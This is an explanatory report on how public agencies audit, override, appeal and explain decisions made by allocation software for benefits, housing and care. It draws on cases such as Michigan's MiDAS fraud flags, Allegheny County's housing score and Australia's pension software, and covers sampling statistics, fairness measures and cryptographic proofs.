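# Auditing and Overriding AI Decisions on Benefits, Budgets and Scarce Resources

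## What an allocation system decides, and what audit, override and appeal mean

Public bodies hand out scarce goods such as council flats, hours of home care, research grants and donor organs. Officials once chose among the applicants using a form, a rulebook and their own judgement. Many now use an allocation system, which is software that decides or recommends who receives a limited good, or how much each person gets. It may apply a legal formula in a few lines of code or use a model trained on thousands of past cases. Either way, it will get some cases wrong, so somebody has to notice the errors and somebody with the power to change the decisions has to correct them. Where the quantity of the good is fixed, giving it to a person whom the agency wrongly refused may mean taking it from somebody else.

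### Four kinds of system

The simplest kind is a rule-based classification, in which people write every step and the software learns nothing from data. For example, an assessor records whether an applicant can wash, dress and cook without help, and the software turns the answers into points and the points into a class of support. Australia classifies older people who apply for home care in roughly this way.

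A predictive score estimates how likely a future event is, and officials use it to rank people. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has ranked homeless households this way since August 2020. According to the county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), the software uses records of shelter stays, jail bookings, hospital claims and other data to estimate the risk of four events over the next twelve months: a psychiatric hospital stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency-room visits, and further homelessness. It combines the four estimates into a score from 1 to 10. Single people who score 10 and families who score 7 or more are the most likely to get housing.

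Optimisers and matching algorithms process the whole pool of applicants and goods at once. An optimiser searches for the set of assignments that yields the highest total of some quantity within fixed limits, while a matching algorithm pairs people with particular items according to priorities and preferences. Systems that offer donor organs to patients are examples. *Ahmad, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Newham* (2009), a ruling by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, describes a much simpler system that a clerk could run with a sorted list. Newham, in east London, let about three quarters of its vacant council homes by inviting applicants to bid, that is, to say which homes they wanted. When several people from the priority group bid for the same home, it went to the one who had been in that group longest.

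The newest kind is a language model that reads the file and recommends an outcome. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) lists ways an agency might use AI on unemployment claims, from digitising scanned forms to deciding claims outright. In a use just short of outright decision, the AI makes a preliminary decision on the merits of a claim, and a human adjudicator reviews it. A language model suits that job because it can read free text, such as an employer's letter about why someone left. The paper covers only possible uses, however, and gives no evidence of how well such recommendations work.

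For checking and correcting decisions, it seems right to count a points table in software as AI, although an agency that runs one can fairly say it isn't. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide to human oversight of public benefits, includes simple eligibility software, while acknowledging that people who favour a narrower definition want it treated separately. A programmer can mistranslate the rule, the input data can contain errors that a caseworker would have spotted, and nobody may be left to use judgement on an odd case. When such a system fails, it also tends to fail for many people at once, and the cause is harder to find than when one clerk misreads a rule. Someone who loses ten hours of care a week needs to know why, whether the figure came from a points table or a neural network. Rule-based systems are also the best documented, with repeated failures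 on record in American health, food and unemployment benefits.

A simpler system does not necessarily do less harm. *Medicaid Home-Based Care* is an account by advocates who fought Arkansas over home care for disabled people. They write that the state replaced an algorithm that had cut people's hours with a technically simpler one, which found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. This is one side's version of the dispute.

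Frota (2026), an official at the International Labour Office, puts more emphasis on the differences between systems. In *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Frota argues that a formula in law, a statistical model and a machine-learning model each fail in their own way, and that people must contest them in different ways. Anyone who has the formula can redo the calculation. Portugal lets people do so in advance, with online calculators that apply the same legal formula as the administration. Nobody can do that by hand with a model built from learned weights, so a claimant has to ask for error rates or an audit of the training data. These differences matter a good deal for how to check a system, but they are no reason to leave the simple ones unchecked.

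### Five applicants and three packages

Suppose that five people apply for home care, and that software scores their need as follows.

| Applicant | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | package |
| B | 74 | package |
| C | 71 | package |
| D | 69 | nothing |
| E | 55 | nothing |

The software computes a score for each case, and the agency ranks cases by score. There is money for three care packages, so A, B and C get one. The cut-off, which is the lowest score among recipients, is 71. Nobody chose that number, and it would be 69 if there were money for four packages or if A moved away.

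Now suppose that D's file omits a recent fall that should have added four points, bringing D's score to 73. If the budget stays the same, D gets C's package and the cut-off rises to 73. C loses the package despite having done nothing wrong and with no change to C's file. This is displacement, the loss to one claimant when a correction gives a fixed resource to another. Helping D without hurting C would require a fourth package.

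If the fall were worth one point, D would rise to 70 and still get nothing, so a real error would have no remedy. If the mistake were instead in B's file, and B should have scored 65, D would have lost a package because of it, but D can't see B's file and B has no reason to complain. An agency that doesn't want to take a package back from C can give D the next one, but then the person who would have received that package loses it and may never find out.

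An entitlement gives the benefit to everyone who meets the conditions. If the law promised a package to anybody scoring 70 or more, correcting D's score to 73 would give D a package without taking C's, and public funds would pay for four. In the Newham case, Baroness Hale made a similar distinction in English housing law. A homeless person who met certain conditions had an individual right to accommodation and could go to the county court over it. A person on the waiting list for council housing, such as Mr Ahmad, had at most a right to have his application considered under a lawful policy. She also recognised that changing the weights can displace people, just as changing an individual decision can. If a court gives one factor more weight, other factors count for less, and the people who lose as a result are not in court.

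### Four ways to check or correct

In an audit, someone other than the operator checks whether a system follows its rules and produces acceptable results. Auditors look at many cases but don't directly change any of them. They can review a random sample of outputs, as Martin and colleagues recommend agencies do in their own monitoring. Allegheny County had an outside body, Eticas, review its housing score for fairness across groups.

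In an override, an official replaces the system's output with a different decision in one case. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), staff can take a case to a conference if the score doesn't fit what the person has told them, and a coordinator makes the final referral.

An appeal is the affected person's request that the agency, a tribunal or a court reconsider a decision. The possible outcomes depend on the reviewer's powers. In merits review, the reviewer can re-examine the facts, the law and the policy and make a new decision. A court that rules only on lawfulness will usually send an unlawful decision back to the agency, and it leaves a poor but lawful one in place.

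Displacement is a standard reason for refusing merits review, and Australia has an unusually precise test for it. *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999), by the Administrative Review Council, which then advised the government on such matters, makes review the normal rule for decisions that affect a person's interests. The Council accepted an exception for finite resources only where the resource is in fact finite and overturning the decision would affect an allocation already made to another party. Medical research grants met the test because the fund could pay for only a proportion of applications. A programme with a notional cap did not meet it if the agency could adjust its estimates to pay for a successful appeal. On that reasoning, D could not have merits review if D's success meant taking back C's package, but could if the agency were able to find money for a fourth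 package. The Attorney-General's Department, in *Administrative Review Council publications*, warns that the guide has not been updated for later law, but still regards it as good policy. Government drafters also still refer to it, in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025).

A suspension halts a system for all cases, by order of the agency, a court or a legislature. Allegheny has a small automatic version in its monitoring software, which since 2025 has held back scores when the incoming data or the results shift by an unusual amount.

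### Four kinds of fault

Which of these will help depends on what has gone wrong.

| Fault | Audit | Override | Appeal | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | Finds it by comparing files with outside evidence | Fixes the case if the official knows the facts | Fixes the case if the person knows of the error | Worthwhile when bad data are widespread |
| Code that departs from the rule | Finds it by recomputing cases | Fixes the case, leaves the code | Fixes the case, leaves the code | Stops new errors until the repair |
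| A rule that is itself bad | Exposes it by comparing results with the purpose | Helps only where officials may depart from the rule | Seldom reaches it | Stops it until someone writes a better one |
| A budget that is too small | Measures the shortfall | Changes who goes without | Changes who goes without | Adds nothing |

Frota, drawing on Amnesty International, reports that Serbia's Social Card, a welfare registry launched in 2022, excluded an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people, often because of outdated or misclassified records. Some files still listed cars that their owners had sold for scrap long ago, and one recorded a donation for a funeral as income. A social worker who visited the household could have corrected such errors, but the same reform removed this override by restricting social workers' discretion to make such visits.

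Claimants have a harder time detecting code that departs from the written rule. Suppose the rule gives four points for any recent fall, but the code gives them only if the fall led to a hospital stay. D might win an appeal, but next month's applicants with similar falls would still lose the four points. Each applicant sees only one score and has nothing to compare it with. An auditor who recomputes a batch of files from the written rule is much more likely to see the pattern.

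Every decision may apply the rule correctly even when the rule itself is bad, as Allegheny's earlier score shows. Statisticians often measure a score by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who went on to suffer the event had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss gives 0.5. The earlier version had an AUC of 0.54 for future homelessness, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges that it was not effectively prioritising the people at highest risk. Its designers had aimed it at hospital stays, emergency visits and jail, which it predicted better. The version the county adopted in 2025 gives homelessness half the weight and has an AUC of 0.68.

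That correction also reduced women's share of the high scores. Among single people with the top score, it fell from 30% to 23%; among families scoring 7 or more, the share headed by women fell from 83% to 71%. The county attributes the change to men's higher risk of homelessness and concludes that the update doesn't substantially shift the allocation of resources. Women who would have made the old cut-off but no longer qualify would find that conclusion hard to accept.

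Some bad rules are set by a higher level of government. In *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2026) objects to the federal "chronic homelessness" criterion, which generally requires a year without a home or repeated episodes over several years, because people get help only after much of the damage is done. The department estimates that allocating by predicted need would prevent 120% more days in shelter. That figure comes from the county that built the model, and days in shelter are only one measure of harm. But if the estimate is roughly right, appeals under the federal rule would not prevent those additional days, even if many succeeded.

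The law also limits what an appeal can do about a bad rule. Where a statute fixes the outcome once certain facts exist, the Administrative Review Council thought that a reviewer could ask only whether those facts had occurred. D could prove the fall but couldn't argue that falls deserve six points. The Council thought reviewers had more room where the rule is only government policy, which they may decline to apply if it is unlawful or tends to produce an unjust result in the case. Courts can strike down a whole scheme, but such challenges are hard to win. Two lower courts held Newham's scheme unlawful because waiting time, not degree of need, decided between most people in the priority group. The House of Lords reversed them. The judges accepted that the system was rough and ready but found it clear, cheap to run and transparent, and expected a finer points system to bring endless challenges.

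Audit, override and appeal cannot enlarge a budget that is too small. In 2019 about 800 units of longer-term housing came free in Allegheny County, and the county assessed more than 2,000 eligible households for them. Even a perfect scoring system with perfect data would have left about 1,200 households without a place. Lord Scott said much the same of Newham, that no allocation system can avoid hard cases where demand so far exceeds the housing stock. The Australian Council left the funding of whole programmes to ministers and parliament, and in the example only they can give D a package and let C keep one.

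## Auditing the records, the code and the outcomes

Auditors have to know that a system exists before they can check it. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI. They listed 433 systems that they were using or had used, only 5% of which appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems, and they had an incentive to classify systems as low risk. However, 167 of the systems were still experiments, which makes these findings less alarming.

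### Records that let an auditor re-run a decision

Suppose that D scores 69 for home care in January, misses the cut-off of 71, and complains in March. By then the agency has added a fall that was missing from D's file and installed a new version of the software. A re-run gives 73, but the auditor can't tell whether the old software misread the file or the old file lacked the fall. The auditor can find out only if the agency kept several things from January, including the old file and the old software.

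| What the agency stores | What an auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|
| The input data as they stood on the day | Tell a wrong fact from a wrong calculation |
| The version of the software | Run the code that produced the decision |
| The points in the rule, or the model's parameters | Reproduce the score |
| The output | See whether the re-run matches |
| Any change by an official, with the reason | Separate the official's errors from the software's |
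| The other applicants' scores and the number of packages | Reproduce the cut-off |

An agency that pays an entitlement can do without the other applicants' scores.

Language models make re-running harder. The agency has to keep the exact instructions and documents it gave the model, and it needs access to the same version of the model, which an outside supplier may withdraw. The same input can also produce different outputs, so one matching re-run proves little. The auditor has to repeat the run many times and count how often the recommendation changes.

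Some laws now require operators to keep logs, but without controls on who can alter them, an auditor may unknowingly re-run a decision from a false record. The Netherlands Court of Audit tested such controls in 2022. The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the court had drawn one up the year before in consultation with government organisations. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covered nine algorithms from nine organisations, chosen through a risk analysis. Three of the nine met every requirement, according to the court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). Six of the organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. General IT controls were weak in the systems used to award housing benefits, assess state pension applications and support businesses during the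 pandemic.

Two organisations had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of them, the National Office for Identity Data, could not independently verify that its software judged the quality of passport photographs correctly. Three of the nine algorithms passed, including one that helps to decide whether people are medically fit to drive and makes some of those decisions automatically. Because the auditors chose the nine by risk, the result is weak evidence of what share of all Dutch government algorithms would pass.

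Auditors could analyse every algorithm in the Court's first study, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), so technical opacity was not the main obstacle. The Court has continued this work by examining three algorithms in each yearly audit of the ministries, according to a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025).

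Services Australia, the agency that pays Australia's age pension, applies the means test and calculates payments with software called ISIS, which is more than 40 years old. It told the Australian National Audit Office, for the 2025–26 report *Administration of the Age Pension*, that no available document lists the pension rules in ISIS. The agency piloted a replacement calculator in 2022, found that it could not assess pensions accurately, and kept ISIS. Auditors can still read the source code, but they must work out what it does before they can check whether it follows the law.

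### Comparing the code with the law

Auditors can make this comparison directly by writing a second, independent calculation from the statute and running both on the same files. Wherever the results differ, at least one is wrong. Real files may contain few unusual cases, so auditors should also invent some, such as a person who turns 67 on the day of the claim or a couple whose savings exceed the limit by one dollar.

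Gules-Guctas's *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?* uses 71 American federal and state court dockets to study what goes wrong when law is translated into code. The dockets are the case files of lawsuits over algorithm-based decisions on disability, unemployment and food benefits. Gules-Guctas attributes departures from the law to flawed data, poor design choices and the systems' inherent limits, rather than to isolated glitches. The dockets can help show how systems fail, but they can't show how often, because they contain only disputes that somebody took to court.

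MiDAS, Michigan's automated system for unemployment claims, combined flawed data with a poor design choice. Michigan Public reported in *State review* (2016) that it flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. In many of them, the state had averaged a claimant's wages for a whole quarter over its weeks. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and truthfully claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging produces wages of $500 in every week, including the eight without work, so the claim looks fraudulent. Even if the software divides correctly, a quarterly total cannot show what the worker earned in a particular week. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same error with annual income.

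Two reviews of the Michigan cases gave very different error rates. A state review of some of the 53,633 cases found that the system had been wrong in 93% of those it checked. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported on a group of 28,000 cases. Staff had reviewed 14,454 of them, upholding 7,582 fraud findings and overturning 6,872, or 47.5%. Quarterly averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals. When the agency finished that August, it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

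Many writers cite only the higher rate. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), for example, applies 93% to nearly 40,000 accused applicants. That figure comes from the cases in the first review. The second review suggests that it is too high for the whole caseload, though even 47.5% is a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud.

A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant was honest. If a finding rested on averaged wages, the agency reversed it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often reluctant to do. Some reversals therefore mean only that nobody could show what the person had earned each week. The agency was right to reverse those findings, since it had never had adequate evidence for them. But even complete logs from MiDAS would not have let an auditor settle those cases, because the weekly wages were missing from the start.

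Code that once matched the law can also stop matching it. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to the Australian Senate, describe problems with the automated suspension and cancellation of jobseekers' payments. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the employment department had cancelled income support unlawfully, in a report subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't". Comparing the code with the law once, at launch, would not catch this, so somebody has to repeat the comparison whenever the law or the code changes.

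### Testing outcomes on a random sample

To measure how often the system as a whole gets cases wrong, auditors draw cases at random, work out the correct result for each and count the mistakes. They can't get this rate by reading the code, because many errors come from the data or from the people who enter it.

How many cases auditors need depends on the question. Suppose they want to show that errors are rare. If the true error rate is p, a random sample of n cases contains no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A system with an error rate of 1% or more would produce an error-free sample of 300 less than one time in twenty, so an auditor who finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For any large sample with no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit at the same confidence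 level.

Estimating a rate takes more cases. To get within a margin d of the true rate at 95% confidence, an auditor needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

cases. For a rate of about 10% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 865. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number to about 3,460. The size of the caseload hardly matters so long as the sample is a small part of it, so a large agency needs few more cases than a small one.

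A very small sample can miss a high error rate. Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs, which runs the age pension for some 3,800 veterans and their partners, has a target of 95% correctness. Between November 2021 and April 2022 it completed 178 claims, checked two and found both correct, a score of 100%. Finding no errors in two claims is consistent with an error rate of more than 75%. In the next six months it checked 13 claims and found five correct. Over three years it checked 76 of 1,249 claims and found 47 correct, or 62%. The Australian auditors considered these samples too small to be representative.

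Services Australia, which pays nearly everyone else, uses a much larger sample. It reviews the income, assets and relationships of several thousand pensioners a year and reassesses what they should have received in a particular fortnight. Of 10,764 people sampled over the three years to June 2024, 3,210 (29.8%) had received the wrong amount, with 12.8% getting too little and 17.0% too much. Yet the agency's accuracy over the same period was 97.0%, because it measures accuracy by money rather than by the number of people paid correctly. Both figures can be right if most errors are modest. Mistakes worth 3% of all spending, spread over 30% of recipients, average about a tenth of the payment for each person affected, if their pensions are of average size.

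For the public finances, the 97% may be the more useful number, though the other 3% was an estimated $5 billion over three years, including $1.33 billion that pensioners were owed but didn't receive. For a pensioner, a three-in-ten chance of a wrong payment matters more. The agency's target was 97%, and it scored 96.95% and 96.97% in the last two years. The Department of Social Services, which is responsible for pension policy, pointed out that the margins of error included the target. For 2023–24, the range was 96.52% to 97.42%. The department has a point, because samples of this size can't show whether the agency missed its target by 0.03 percentage points.

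These are error rates for the whole process, and most of the error may not come from the software. The largest risks are assets and investment income that people fail to declare, or that they or the agency get wrong. Services Australia relies mainly on what applicants declare, and it doesn't obtain the records of property and vehicles that state authorities hold. The sample also includes only people who receive a pension, so it can't show how many applicants the agency wrongly refused. In the home-care example, a sample of recipients would include A, B and C but not D. When a good is scarce, auditors also need to sample refusals and record whether each error moved somebody across the cut-off, as the four missing points did for D but would not have done for A.

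Sample reviews of the same programme failed for twelve years to identify overpayments caused by a software error. In June 2010, a new release of ISIS began automatically transferring some people from other benefits to the age pension, but for some of them it left superannuation, or private retirement savings, out of the means test. Staff reported the problem in 2019, and the agency thought it had fixed it that December. Further cases appeared in 2021 and 2022, and a successful fix came only in December 2022. Services Australia then identified 175,032 affected recipients and eventually waived 26,409 overpayments worth $19.8 million.

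Bad luck probably doesn't explain why the reviewers missed the error. Suppose only a tenth of the 26,409 people were being overpaid at any one time. That would be about one in every thousand pensioners, so a yearly sample of 3,500 would contain three or four of them, and the reviewers would have had dozens of chances over twelve years. It seems more likely that they reviewed affected cases and trusted the computer's arithmetic. A sample tests the software only if someone recalculates each case outside it, and Services Australia's own review found that the agency had no process for independently calculating the payments that ISIS determined. The review also found that the agency trained staff to trust the system and gave them little practice in calculating by hand.

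Samples can miss much rarer faults by chance. If a fault affects one case in 10,000, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of containing it, and raising that to 95% would take about 30,000 cases. Invented test cases can find such faults with much less work, provided that somebody thinks of the right ones.

The pension audit also shows why the auditor should be someone other than the operator. Services Australia assured the Department of Social Services every year that its controls were operating effectively and that it had tested payments on schedule. The national auditors found that in 2023–24 the agency tested no age pension transactions after payment. The agency has since agreed to document its rules and check the payment rates that the software produces. On 9 April 2026 the Australian parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit (2026) adopted an inquiry into the pension's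 administration.

Even a reliable error rate for software needs to be compared with the error rate for officials, who make mistakes too. Ho and colleagues argue that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, requires agencies to measure whether people or software are more likely to deprive someone of a benefit wrongly. They report that in 2023 American states made nearly half of their food-assistance denials improperly or without adequate notice. That figure is a reason not to assume that manual work is accurate, but it isn't quite comparable with the error rate for MiDAS because it counts correct denials with inadequate notice as failures.

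### Comparing error rates between groups

The average error rate can be acceptable even when the rate for some groups is much worse, so auditors repeat the test by sex, age group or nationality. This requires larger samples. If a group makes up 5% of the caseload, a random sample of 865 will contain about 43 of its members, and the margin around a 10% error rate grows from 2 percentage points to about 9. Auditors usually draw a separate sample from each group to solve this.

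Deciding which rates should be equal is harder. Suppose a benefits agency uses a score to choose which claims to investigate for fraud, and two groups of 1,000 claimants differ in how many of their claims are fraudulent.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims that the software flags | 120 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
| Honest claims that the software flags | 120 | 60 |
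| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| Share of honest claimants with a flag | 120 of 800 (15%) | 60 of 900 (6.7%) |

The system catches 60% of the fraud in each group, and half of its flags in each group are correct. But an honest person in group X is more than twice as likely to be investigated as an honest person in group Y.

Better programming can't remove this conflict unless it also removes the errors. Let p be the share of fraudulent claims in a group, c the share of them that the software catches, and v the share of flags that are correct. The share of honest people with a flag is then

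c × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

If c and v are the same for both groups and p differs, the result must differ, except when the software flags no honest person or catches no fraud. The agency could equalise the burden on honest claimants by setting a higher cut-off for group X, but it would then catch less of the fraud in that group, and a flag would indicate a different likelihood of fraud in each group. An auditor can report all three measures, but which of them should be equal is a political question, and it seems wrong to leave it to whoever writes the software.

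The amount of fraud is also uncertain, since an agency usually knows the truth only about people it has investigated. If officials investigated one group more in the past, the records will show more fraud in that group. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, argues that historical biases against the poor enter fraud-detection systems in this way. Investigating some claims at random, whatever their score, would give auditors a fairer baseline, though it would also bother people whom nobody suspects.

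Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. In tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, so its developers reweighted the training data to reduce the gap. In a 2023 pilot with real applications, the reweighted model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. The city dropped it. Equal error rates in past data did not carry over to new applicants, which is a good reason to test a system again on real applications while it is still easy to abandon.

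Many agencies don't measure bias at all. In 2022 the Dutch auditors found that the police system for predicting where and when crime would occur did not check for bias, and they called the police's response to this finding worrying. Their latest algorithm audit concerns another police system, iTrechter, which applies profiles to data such as camera readings of number plates. In the Dutch House of Representatives' *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of questions and answers, the auditors say that the police justified the characteristics in the profiles with objective information, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination, but took no measures against indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking characteristic singles out a protected group. Neither system allocates benefits, but a benefits score could have the same gap, because justifying each characteristic does not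 show whether results differ between groups.

### Cryptographic proof of correct procedure

All these audits require someone to see the files, and often a rule that the agency wants to keep secret so that people can't game it. Cryptography can reduce how much an outsider has to see, and *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll and colleagues, 2017) proposed using it this way. Ho and colleagues cite the paper among proposals for tools to ensure procedural regularity, which means that the authority fixes a rule in advance and applies the same rule to everyone.

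The first tool is a commitment. Before applications open, the home-care agency combines its scoring rule with a long random number and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The agency then publishes the string. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the agency can't later produce a different rule that gives the same string. The agency does the same with each applicant's file once the file is complete.

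The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that lets anyone check that a statement is true without learning anything else. For D, the statement would be that a rule matching the first string, applied to a file matching D's string, gives 69. D's adviser can check the proof with public software without seeing the rule. Another proof could show, without revealing the scores, that exactly three of the five were 71 or higher. If the agency breaks ties by lottery, it must also commit to a source of random numbers that it can't control alone. Otherwise it could repeat the draw until it got the winner it wanted.

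This improves auditability, because detecting that a system departed from its rules takes less information from fewer people. With the proofs, D needs a few public strings and some software instead of the secret rule and the other four files. The proofs would expose an agency that favoured a councillor's mother with a different rule or changed the points after seeing who had applied. Commitments would also have helped the Dutch organisations that did not know who had access to their data, since a committed file that was later changed would no longer match its string. Where the agency can publish its rule and cut-off, however, D may be able to check the result by hand.

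Researchers have extended such proofs to machine learning. The agency commits to the model's parameters and proves that this model produced the output. The proof must cover every multiplication in the model, so the extra computation grows with the model's size. A points table needs little, while a large language model needs a great deal.

The proof shows only that the committed rule, applied to the committed file, produces the score. It would hold for D's score of 69 even though the file omitted the fall. Michigan could have proved that it averaged every claimant's wages the same way, and Services Australia could have proved that it ran the same code for all 175,032 people whose savings it mishandled. Because a statute is written in ordinary language, someone still has to judge whether the committed code follows it. Nor can any proof show that falls should get four points rather than six.

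Proofs about fairness have a similar limit. An agency can prove that a secret model flags honest people in two groups at the same rate in a committed set of past cases. Somebody must still choose that measure and decide whether the past cases resemble current ones. Amsterdam's corrected model might well have passed such a test before its pilot.

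## Explaining a decision so that it can be checked

D needs an explanation to see that the file doesn't mention a fall, because a cryptographic proof would not show this. How much D can check with the explanation depends on the kind of system used to make the decision.

### Points systems

An agency that uses a points table can send applicants their itemised scores. With invented points, D's might look like this.

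| Item | What the file records | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Washing | Needs help every day | 25 |
| Dressing | Needs help on some days | 14 |
| Cooking | Cannot cook | 18 |
| Household | Lives with a partner | 12 |
| Recent falls | None | 0 |
| Total | | 69 |

D can add up the column and compare each line with the truth without using statistics, and will notice that the line about falls is wrong. But D can't check C's score of 71, or find out whether C got 25 points for the same answer about washing.

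A counterfactual explanation is shorter and gives the smallest change in the facts that would have changed the decision. Assuming C's score was right, D needed three more points, because two would only have tied them. Suppose living alone is worth 15 points instead of 12. Measured in points, the smallest sufficient change is then for D to live alone, which would bring the score to 72. But D has a partner and is unlikely to leave them to get a care package, so this explanation is accurate but doesn't help D. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) acknowledges this problem and suggests giving people several different counterfactuals. If the agency added that a recent fall would have brought the score to 73, D would notice the mistake and know that it was worth appealing.

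### Learned scores

A model that learned its weights from past cases may still be simple enough to read. If it amounts to ten questions with a few points for each answer, the agency can itemise the score as it would with any other points table. Otherwise the model is a black box, meaning that it is too complicated for people to follow or its owner keeps it secret. The agency can then run separate software to estimate how much each item in the file contributed to the score.

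*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explaining black boxes afterwards, instead of building readable models from the start, is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do great harm. One reason is that many after-the-fact explanations are themselves simplified models of the original. If the simplified model matched the original for everybody, the agency could use it instead. If it doesn't, some people receive a wrong account of their own score and have no way of knowing it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting, and that most people who use it for serious decisions never try to build a readable model that is as accurate.

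*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* argues that claimants don't need to understand a model to challenge its output. Its method produces a counterfactual by running the real model, rather than a simplified copy, on altered facts, so the result is true of that model. The method also works on neural networks, and the paper applies it to a small one with 941 weights that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-test score.

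However, somebody has to define the "smallest" change. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that different facts are rarely on comparable scales. Is a year of age a bigger change than $1,000 of income? In the law-school example, one student had a grade average of 2.7, a test score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. With one measure of distance, the nearest profile with an average prediction had a test score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual American scale of 0 to 4. When the measure allowed for how widely each number varies between students, the answer became a grade average of 2.9 and a test score of 34.1. The network was the same both times, but a student would draw quite different lessons from the two answers. The paper recommends the distance

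d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where x is the person's actual profile, x′ is the altered one, and MADₖ measures the typical spread of fact k. This tends to favour changing a few facts and leaving the rest alone.

In the same example, the counterfactuals for Black students included a change of race. This is evidence that race affected the prediction, and an applicant could use it in a discrimination complaint. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race had no effect, because it describes only some of the facts on which the prediction depends.

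Another reply to Rudin is that, for material such as free text or scanned images, there may be no readable model that performs as well as a black box. This objection seems weaker for benefit scores, which mostly use records in tables, and an agency can always build both kinds of model and compare them. Another fair objection is that people can misjudge a model they can read. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* cites a study in which an algorithm became less accurate and slightly more racist when it used mainly features that people considered fair.

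Another problem with explanations that assign credit to each fact is that the methods often disagree. Suppose a learned score adds 10 points for people who both live alone and have had a recent fall, and nothing for people with only one of these. Three methods give different results here, all calculated correctly, because they measure different things. The first removes each fact in turn and gives each credit for 10, since removing either one loses all 10 points. The second starts with somebody who has neither and adds one fact, which changes nothing, so each gets zero. The third averages over the orders in which the facts could be added and gives each 5.

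*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compares six explanation methods on eight models and four real datasets. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners had no established, principled way to resolve the disagreements. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. In a dispute over benefits, the agency usually chooses the method, so it could pick whichever one makes its decision look best. Rudin's case therefore seems strong here, even if it is weaker elsewhere.

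### Cut-offs and who can check them

When applicants compete for a fixed number of places, D needs both a complete account of the score and the cut-off to understand the decision. If the agency publishes a cut-off of 71, D can see that a score of 69 was too low, and anyone who scored 73 but did not get a place knows that something went wrong.

*Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions* separates two doubts a student may have. The first is whether the software computed the student's place correctly, which published cut-offs can resolve. The second is whether the authority used the procedure it promised. Resolving this doubt requires both cut-offs and a procedure that asks students about one school at a time, so that they learn about their options along the way. A laboratory experiment supported both solutions.

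Some Chinese cities have chosen their admission procedures partly so that students can check their own results. The best high schools in these cities reserve half or more of their places for students from particular middle schools, to help those from weaker ones. Hu and Zhang (2025), in *Verifiable affirmative action in Chinese high school admissions*, found that 23 of 35 major cities fill the reserved and open places in separate stages, each with its own cut-offs. Students can compare their scores with the cut-offs to see whether they got the best school open to them. Filling all the places in a single stage can produce results that look wrong. For example, three students may enter the same school, with the highest and lowest scorers in open places and the middle one in a reserved place. Shenzhen switched from a single-stage procedure that can do this to a two-stage one in 2022. The drawback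 of two stages is that students may have to choose between a safe place in the first and the chance of a better one in the second.

Published cut-offs help only if they are accurate. Suppose an official gives C's package to E, who scored 55, and publishes B's score of 74 as the cut-off. C, who scored 71, sees nothing wrong. E could see that 55 is below the cut-off but benefits from keeping quiet. If C and E compared letters, they could prove the fraud without seeing anyone else's file.

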